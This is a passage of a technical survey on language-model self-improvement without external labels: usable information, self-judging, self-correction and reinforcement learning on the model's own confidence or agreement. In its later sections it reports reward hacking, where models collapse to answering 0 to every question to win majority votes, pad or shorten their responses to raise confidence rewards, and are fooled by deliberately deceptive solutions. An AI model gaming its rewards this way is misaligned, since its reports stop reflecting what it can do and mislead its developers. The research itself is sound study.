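Xu and colleagues capture the difference by keeping the formula for mutual information but restricting the predictor to a specified family, such as programs that read plain language. Usable information is how much seeing X reduces the average penalty for predicting Y under that restriction. If the enemy is equally likely to attack or wait, the coded message contains zero usable bits for this family, and the deciphered message contains one. Deciphering is a deterministic calculation, so computation alone can increase usable information.

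### Measuring what a limited learner can learn

Usable information measures how well a limited predictor can do, but not how much it has to learn to do it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much it has to learn, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. They describe a dataset in two parts. The first is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second is the extra bits needed to specify the actual data given those probabilities. Epiplexity is the length in bits of the program that makes the total description shortest, among all programs that run within a fixed time limit. The number of extra bits needed with that program is the dataset's time-bounded entropy.

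A page of alternating zeros and ones has little entropy and little epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A page of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern that a program could use to predict it. Data has high epiplexity when a long program predicts it enough better than a short one to justify the extra length.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity as the area between the loss curve, which plots the penalty as training proceeds, and the curve's final level. Suppose the penalty averages 8 bits per token over the first million tokens, 5 over the second million and 4 over the third, where it settles. The area is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 million bits. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the curve stays flat, and small for alternating digits, because the curve drops almost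 at once. This method is rough. A stricter one, which compares a student network with its teacher throughout training, usually gives figures several times smaller but tends to rank datasets similarly.

One of the paper's experiments uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

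| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last under all three rules, so in Shannon's theory the last row adds no information. For a network with limited computing power, however, rule 54 produced a lot to learn. Such rules can generate small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can use these regularities to predict the outcome without simulating every step. In a further experiment with rule 54, models that could write out the intermediate rows did worse until the computing budget passed a certain threshold. Then they suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the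 short rule itself and no longer needed the shortcuts.

Computation can therefore create something worth learning, which is the core of the reply to the information argument. But in these experiments an ordinary program computed the correct last rows, which gave the networks an external signal. A language model that had to work out its own training examples would sometimes get them wrong. Also, epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues caution that learning a lot of it doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. For example, learning how patterns collide is unlikely to help a model answer questions about tax law.

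### Consequences that language models have missed

Language models leave a lot of the information in their training text unused. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before the title of a film she had directed. When the model was given one of these descriptions and had to choose the matching name, its accuracy was close to zero. It answered almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, and also when it was fine-tuned on the dataset together with inferences that a language model had drawn from it. Those inferences added no new facts about Daphne Barrington, but they restated the existing ones in a form that the model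 could use after fine-tuning.

The researchers' instructions included worked examples of reversed statements, which showed the model what kind of consequence to look for. The benefit may also be narrow. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that training on such added inferences did not carry over at all to new structures of knowledge. The models had apparently learned particular consequences without learning to draw them in general.

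*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works on ordinary text and at a much larger scale. The method finds pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, trains a model to write the second after reading the first, and then has it write a vast number of new documents. A model with three billion weights learned more from the old and new documents together than from repeating the old ones. The improvement was a significant fraction of what 20 times as much original text could have provided. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the model that writes the new documents learns from the collection itself and has no stronger teacher. The gains must therefore come from relations between documents that standard training had missed. However, the experiment ran for only one round and kept the original text in the training data.

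### New facts and derived consequences

Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways for a learner to remain open-ended. It can search further through the consequences of what it already has, or it can take in new measurements. A model in a closed loop can do only the first. It could in principle find a proof that nobody has written down, but it cannot work out by reasoning how a coin landed after its training ended, or what an unmeasured sample weighs, unless its data contained some clue.

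A consequence derived from existing data can be an important discovery. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. The records of Uranus already contained the information, and months of calculation made it accessible. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularity. Both predictions came from good data and the same kind of reasoning, and observation was needed to show which was correct.

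Mathematics is the best case for a closed loop because proofs don't require observations of the world. Even there, the learner has to decide which consequences are worth deriving and notice when it has derived one incorrectly. The information argument doesn't help with either problem, since its limit applies equally to good and bad methods.

### What directs the work

Any set of facts has infinitely many consequences, and most of them are useless. One way to choose among them is to look for material a model can learn from. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains one model to write data for another. After each batch, the first model is rewarded according to how much the second model's loss falls on the generated text collected so far. Random text brings little reward because the second model can't get better at predicting it, and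 trivial text brings little because there is hardly anything to learn. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

Another approach is to build hard problems from easy ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small networks on short tasks, joined their answers into answers for longer tasks, and trained them again on the results. A network that began with routes through one room of a grid learned to navigate up to 13 rooms. The networks made little or no progress when they labelled the long routes directly instead of joining shorter answers.

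Success depended heavily on initial accuracy. Networks that started out solving 99.4% of single rooms finished with an average accuracy of 80.9% on routes of 2 to 13 rooms, while those that started at 79.9% finished at 19.4%. This fits with errors compounding from room to room. If each room is an independent step, a network gets a whole 13-room route right about 92% of the time at 99.4% accuracy per room, and about 5% of the time at 79.9%.

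The rule for joining answers can also be wrong. It works for 1133 + 2244, where joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 gives the correct answer, 3377. In 1160 + 2245, the right-hand sum is 105, so the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such labels eventually made the networks worse. Shin and colleagues restored progress by discarding every case in which a digit carried across the join. The filter did not use the correct answers, but it relied on the researchers' knowledge of when the rule fails. They also supplied the rule and the way to divide up each problem, and they leave open how a model might discover these on its own.

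### What catches the errors

A model can detect some of its errors by comparing its beliefs with one another. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write statements, along with others that followed from or contradicted them, and estimate how likely each was to be true. They then selected the most probable combination of true and false labels that contained no contradiction, and trained the model on the result.

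Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to "Charlie Chaplin died in 1977" and a 60% chance to "Charlie Chaplin lived in the 21st century". If it judged each statement separately, it would accept both. Since they can't both be true, the method compares the remaining combinations. Accepting only the first scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, accepting only the second scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and accepting neither scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The method therefore accepts the first statement and rejects the second.

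On a test of factual claims, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels for the training statements. Without the consistency check, it rose only to 77.5%. Facts about Chaplin can't be derived from logic alone, but the improvement doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the model already contained the information in a scattered and partly contradictory form.

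Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question if the model's initial answers to related questions are right often enough and seeing a correct one helps enough with the new question. If the initial answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct one must make a correct answer to the new question at least 1.25 times as likely. The guarantee therefore requires a model that is already fairly reliable on the subject. The consistency check also can't detect a mistake that agrees with everything the model derives from it. If the model consistently gave Chaplin's birth year as 1899 and calculated his age at death from that date, the two statements would be consistent but wrong.

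## Models that judge their own answers

A model that can't reliably find the right answer may still tell right answers from wrong ones, as in the digit-sum check on 17 × 24. If it does so better than chance, it can train on only the answers it judges correct, and the retrained model should be right more often.

### One round of filtering

In a typical round, the model writes several answers to each question, then labels each one correct or incorrect. A program discards the ones labeled incorrect, and the model trains on the rest.

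Suppose 30% of the answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it keeps 240 of the 300 right ones and 280 of the 700 wrong ones, so 46% of the kept answers are right. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, it would keep 240 right answers and 560 wrong ones, and the share would stay at 30%. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, training on the kept answers would make the next model worse.

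Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is two in this example. If that ratio stayed at two, a second round would raise the share of right answers to 63% and a third to 77%. But if the judge makes the same mistakes every time, the wrong answers that passed once will pass again, and the share will stay at 46%.

Overall acceptance rates can also be misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 50% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A judge that accepts 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether right or wrong, raises the share of right answers from 30% to 42%. But it has only favored easier questions, so training on the kept answers would not make the model more accurate on any question.

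### Measuring the generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by filtering the answers to each question separately. It defines the generation-verification gap as the model's average accuracy after it filters its answers, minus its average accuracy before. In the first example, if all the questions are alike, the gap is 16 percentage points. The relative gap divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement, which here is 16/70, or about 23%.

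They measured both quantities on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 answers to each mathematics problem. When the models wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pretraining. The growth looked roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computing power would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models solved some of the problems but gained nothing with nearly every method of judging.

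Song and colleagues used different models to generate and judge answers. A stronger judge increased the gain from judging, while a stronger generator reduced it because better models make subtler mistakes. When one model does both jobs, these effects oppose each other, so a better model doesn't necessarily gain more in absolute terms from judging its own answers.

The gap also depended on the task. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, although checking a grid seems easy. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to about 26%, while the version with 7 billion weights gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it.

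Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models aren't always better at recognising a right answer than at producing it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed with further training. Later training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition, which could open the gap again. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither produce nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not produce somewhat better-known ones, and could do both with well-known ones.

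The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave the models candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had the models produce their own. A model that would recognise "Hoibalbali" but never writes it can't select it. Models can also still accept outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both as correct.

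Repeating the process soon stopped helping. In Song and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning to write answers in the format the test required. After several rounds, the models were also less likely to solve a problem even once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge rejected correct but unusual answers.

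### Sharpening and the coverage condition

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of where these gains come from. It describes self-improvement as sharpening, which moves probability towards the answers the model itself rates most highly. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to the complete answer.

Judging its own answers can help a model because a model that writes one word at a time may miss the answer it rates most probable. Suppose it starts with "Because" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. It starts with "Since" the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most probable word at each step leads to "Because" and a 20% answer. Finding the most probable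 complete answer can be extremely hard in general, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Training the model on the most probable of many sampled answers adds no information, but it makes the most probable answer easier to reach. Once that answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most probable word at each step always finds it.

The method works only if the favourite is among the samples. In 50 samples, an answer with a probability of 5% appears at least once about 92% of the time, and an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 about 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure how hard the favourite is to sample with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1/p, where p is the probability of the favourite answer. If p is 5% for every question, the coefficient is 20. If p is one half for 99 questions and one in 10,000 for the hundredth, the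 coefficient is about 102, nearly all of it due to that last question.

Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit when answers are related closely enough for the learner to estimate the ratings of ones it hasn't tried. They show this for a simple class of models.

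The theorem concerns the answer the model favours, which may be wrong. The model that usually gives 398 for 17 × 24 would always give 398 if sharpened by probability alone. To improve, a model must give the right answer enough probability to appear among the samples, and must rate it above the wrong ones.

In tests, the model's own ratings were often informative. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, kept the most probable and trained small models on the answers they kept. Compared with choosing the most likely word at each step, this raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% in relative terms on a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 2% on grade-school ones. They reported the best version from each training run, so these figures are probably somewhat high. When they selected answers without training on them, drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. Short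 answers tend to be more probable, so the selection could favour answers that left out the working.

### Coherence across many questions

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) look for the hidden knowledge in the relations between answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that the model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on those before it.

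In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Someone who chooses each sauce separately might pick mustard and ketchup, but mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair because its probability is 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

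To search for coherent answers, a program repeatedly picks one question, gives the model its current answers to the others, and has it answer the chosen question again. For example, a model given its own answers 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 is more likely to answer 408 for 17 × 24, even if its most probable answer to that question alone is 398. Coherence can therefore correct some errors that sharpening each answer separately would reinforce. The other answers may also make a rare answer more probable, which improves its coverage.

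Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with one billion weights, using sets of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside the sets. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round, which came about halfway through on average, requires the correct answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different test conditions, so the method may mostly have recovered ability that the original prompt did not bring out. In early runs the answers sometimes became nearly uniform, and the researchers reduced this by generating half of the new answers with the original prompt.

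In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion weights gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately. The honest solutions scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 wrote the false solutions on request, and a model's unintentional errors may be much more consistent with one another.

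The obvious objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining has already made most such theories improbable, and that the supervision in their method comes from the pretrained model. They add that new observations have usually exposed mistaken ideologies by contradicting them. That seems right, but new observations are an external signal, so they concede much of the objection with this second reply. They also prove that a pretrained model is a good starting point for this kind of search in a certain worst case, but caution that they have not shown it beats other methods in practice.

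### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judging with training on true labels, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, his statement would make Ann one too, but then her statement about him would be false. So Bob is a knave, and Ann is a knight. A proposed solution can be checked by testing each statement once, but the number of possible solutions doubles with each added person, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight.

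In the basic method, Google's Gemma 3 model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers usually labelled a solution good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. They trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones. In a variant with revision, the model criticised and rewrote its solutions, and the researchers paired a rejected version with the accepted one that followed. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles two to eight.

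| Size of Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The column for the models' own verdicts shows the best result from four acceptance thresholds. For the smallest model, the other three thresholds reduced accuracy. With revision, the largest model came within 0.8 points of its accuracy when trained on true labels, a difference small enough to be noise. It gained 87% of the improvement that true labels brought, compared with 72% for the middle model.

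The models' skill as judges helps explain why results differed between model sizes. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the smallest model accepted 16 right and 15 wrong, so filtering hardly changed the mixture. The middle model accepted 26 right and 21 wrong. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right and only 9 wrong, so its judgement improved along with its answers. These samples are small, but they show that training in a closed loop can improve a model's judgement, at least for a while.

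Each additional round of training helped the middle model less. Three rounds raised its accuracy to 44.1%. One round on puzzles with two or three people, followed by one on puzzles with four or five, raised it to 44.8%. When the researchers used true labels in the second stage, accuracy reached 53.3%, whether or not they had also used them in the first. The model's own verdicts were therefore an adequate substitute for labels on the easy puzzles but not on the harder ones. Qi and colleagues describe the remaining gap as 8 to 13 points, but the larger figure compares one round of self-judging with two stages of training. With one round for each method, the gap is about 6 points.

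Qi and colleagues also measured pass@1, the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, and pass@32, the share it solves at least once in 32 attempts. Over three rounds, the middle model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. They take this as evidence of sharpening, since the model became more likely to give solutions it could already find but solved hardly any new puzzles.

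That reading is probably right, though pass@32 is a weak test on these puzzles. Guessing at random 32 times per puzzle would solve a four-person puzzle 87% of the time, and would solve about 60% of the whole test set. A model could learn to reason through puzzles it had previously solved only by luck, and its pass@32 would hardly change. Answers to competition mathematics problems are much harder to guess, and pass@32 also stayed at about 94% on those, but pass@1 rose only from 75.8% to 78.3%.

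Self-judging was less effective elsewhere. It raised the score of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights from 17.3% to 19.4% on the knights and knaves puzzles, while training with true labels raised it to 30.6%. When the researchers trained the middle Gemma model on a broad collection of reasoning questions, including proofs and open-ended science problems, it gained at most three points on any of five tests and lost slightly on one. They suspect the model could not reliably distinguish sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

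### Revising an answer

A model can also use its judgement to correct an answer instead of discarding it. Early evidence on this was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Asking the model to look for problems apparently made it more likely to switch options, whether or not its first choice was wrong.

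Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which was the main failure without labels. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, they reached 83.0% on the mathematics questions, but a simple vote among the same number of independent answers reached 88.2%. Qiu and colleagues treat debate as a form of coherence optimisation, so this result counts against one version of their method.

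More recent models do better, mostly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to make logical formulas true by assigning true or false to each variable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

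Other models also gained on the reasoning questions. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on a set of expert-level questions. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing power, such as voting, so some of these gains may come from having a second attempt. The 2023 study also did not include the logical formulas, so it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

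Models may sometimes fail to correct errors that they are able to spot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models and found that they corrected wrong claims more often when the claims were labeled as coming from a software tool. A model may therefore be better at judging statements than its reviews of its own work suggest.

Developers can also train models directly to judge their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to verify their solutions became much more accurate judges, including of other models' work, and caught more errors partway through their own reasoning. Such training needs examples of good and bad verdicts. If those examples come from known answers, the trained model contains a stored external signal, as a reward model does. Recent commercial models may contain one too, so their ability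 to correct themselves is not good evidence that a model could learn to do so without an external signal.

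## Reinforcement learning on a model's own confidence and agreement

When a model filters its own answers, the gains shrink within a few rounds. Reinforcement learning instead applies the model's judgement hundreds of times, changing the weights slightly after each batch of answers. A program computes the score, called an intrinsic reward, from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. Training on such rewards often raises accuracy at first, sometimes about as much as training on the correct answers does. If training goes on long enough, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

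### Two kinds of intrinsic reward

For an agreement reward, the model answers the same question N times. Each attempt y then scores

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N, and 0 otherwise.

A confidence reward needs only one attempt. A common version is the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote,

r(y) = (1/T) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, this is zero if the model was certain of every token and about −0.69 if it gave each one a probability of one half. Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. Confidence is available for any text.

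### Two starting points

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 25%. On a second question, the 40% and 35% are swapped. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. He et al. derive the update that best balances a voting reward against this penalty. It multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The table assumes that this factor is two and that each update starts from the result of the last.

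| Updates | Initial favourite | Runner-up | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Training raises accuracy from 40% to 99.9% if the model's most likely answer is right, and lowers it from 35% to 0.1% if that answer is wrong. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

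He and colleagues prove that the probability of the model's most common answer approaches one geometrically if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards and conclude that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. In a test on four problems with 1,024 attempts per vote, the winning answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 updates.

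When two answers are close in probability, the less probable one can win the vote by chance. With 64 attempts, an answer the model gives 40% of the time beats one it gives 35% of the time only about 68% of the time, and with 1,024 attempts about 97%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from the error that occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More attempts reduce the sampling error, but if the most probable answer is wrong, they make it more likely to win the vote.

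### Early gains

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a test's questions without the answers, using a voting reward, and then scored them on the same test. The model made 64 attempts at each question to settle the vote, and 32 of them were used to update the model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights and extra training in mathematics.

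| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, hard competition problems | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, easier competition problems | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics problems | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, training on the true answers did only slightly better. Other models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0%.

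Part of the improvement probably came from tidier output. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the earlier ones may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

If training only sharpened a model's answers to each question separately, its accuracy could never exceed that of its initial majority votes. Yet on AMC, the smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that level. An update for one question also changes weights that the model uses for others, so strengthening a habit on one question can change which answer gets the most votes on another. He et al. saw this when they trained a model on single problems whose highest-scoring attempts were mostly wrong. The model grew more confident in its errors on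 those problems but began to solve two others it had previously got wrong.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, the "lucky hit", in which most attempts get the correct reward even though the vote picked a wrong answer. On AIME, the vote initially found the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 17 give the winning wrong answer, 5 give the right answer and 78 give various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly denies the 5 a reward, but it correctly gives the other 78 no reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct. The update still makes the winning wrong answer more probable and every other answer less probable, including the right one, so any benefit has to come from the update's effect on other questions.

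### Unanimous and wrong

Zuo and colleagues trained on at most 500 questions at a time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger training sets, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two of its three sets, the model's best scores on separate tests matched those from training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 competition problems, accuracy rose about as fast as with true answers for 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while training on the true answers kept improving the model. The reward jumped suddenly as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question.

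A model that always gives the same answer wins every vote unanimously, and learning to do this is much easier than learning mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original version, but the penalty's weight was only 0.001, so it barely restrained the model. In He and colleagues' formula, that weight would let the majority answer's odds grow by a factor of e^1000.

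*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives two examples from a Qwen model with three billion weights after 846 updates on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water, the model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole, got the correct 68.4 grams, and gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every attempt gave the same answer, so every attempt earned the full reward for agreement. The model could still work out the answers to these questions, but training had taught it not to report them. Across the study's models, this voting reward brought lasting gains only to one with extra mathematical training. Self-certainty, a confidence reward that favours next-token distributions far from uniform, led to collapse in every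 setting.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that answering 0 to every problem would fool a majority vote. Their method instead rewards solutions whose steps consistently favor their own final answer. After each step, a program measures which of the candidate final answers the model finds most probable. In correct solutions, this tends to be the solution's own answer from early on, while in incorrect ones it changes more. A Llama model with three billion weights reached 51.2% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. The sucrose solution would presumably score badly as long as some other attempt ended in 68.4. But once every attempt ends in 0, the program has no other candidate answer to compare. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for unexpected steps, partly to keep the answers varied.

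### How and when different rewards fail

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, tuning the settings for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, though the failures looked different. It fell most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

One reward was the probability of the whole response, which favours short responses because the token probabilities multiply. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.90 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.37. The model's responses became too brief as a result.

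Averaging over tokens removes that bias but favors responses padded with predictable text. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has an average log probability of −0.105. Adding 900 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.999 each raises the average to −0.011. The model padded its responses with repeated text when trained with either of the two rewards that averaged over tokens.

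Changing the batch size, the number of attempts, the sampling temperature or the penalty mostly affected how soon the collapse came. With the most stable combination, it came after about 1,000 updates. He and colleagues conclude that the timing depends mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matches its accuracy. By update 200, almost all of a small Qwen2.5 model's rewards were wrong, while more than 80% were still correct for a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed by update 40.

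The paper proposes using the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, the test predicted those gains well while using less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training. Counting the correct rewards requires true answers, although the paper describes the test as not needing them.

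### Why a few problems are safer than many

The number of training problems also mattered. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more ended with high rewards for wrong answers. The model improved on separate tests even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly every initial vote was wrong. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise the answers it gives most often to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

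*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism. Some changes to a network affect the answer to one problem, while others shift the answers to all problems the same way, for example towards 0. With 32 problems per update, 600 updates cover each problem 600 times in a set of 32, but only about once in a set of 16,384. In a small set, the model therefore settles quickly on a separate answer for each problem. In a large set, its answers stay unsettled for longer, and meanwhile updates from all the problems change the shared weights. If those weights come to favour one answer slightly, that answer wins more votes, which strengthens the bias towards it.

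In Ding's simplest model, with two possible answers and three attempts per vote, a problem amplifies the tilt if its more likely answer has a probability below about 79%. Above that, it dampens the tilt, so models that start out confident don't collapse. Ding's model also has a critical number of problems, above which they all end up with the same answer. This number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the shared weights' influence, so doubling the influence cuts it to about a quarter. In a small network, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and caused it again by putting the direction back. The theory could rank these runs by risk, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

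### Keeping other answers alive

The obvious remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a reward must be. They model a single question with n possible answers. An answer with probability pᵢ earns a reward of pᵢ, its chance of matching another attempt, and an exploration term of strength c pulls every probability towards 1/n. Under one standard form of the update, the probabilities follow

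dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²) + c(1/n − pᵢ).

Population geneticists call this a selection–mutation equation. Each answer is a variant whose fitness equals its frequency, and exploration is mutation at rate c. Unlike random drift, this process systematically favours whichever answer is already common. When successors only copied the model that usually gives 398 for 17 × 24, the correct answer, 408, had a 37.5% chance of taking over. With an agreement reward and many attempts per vote, it has almost no chance.

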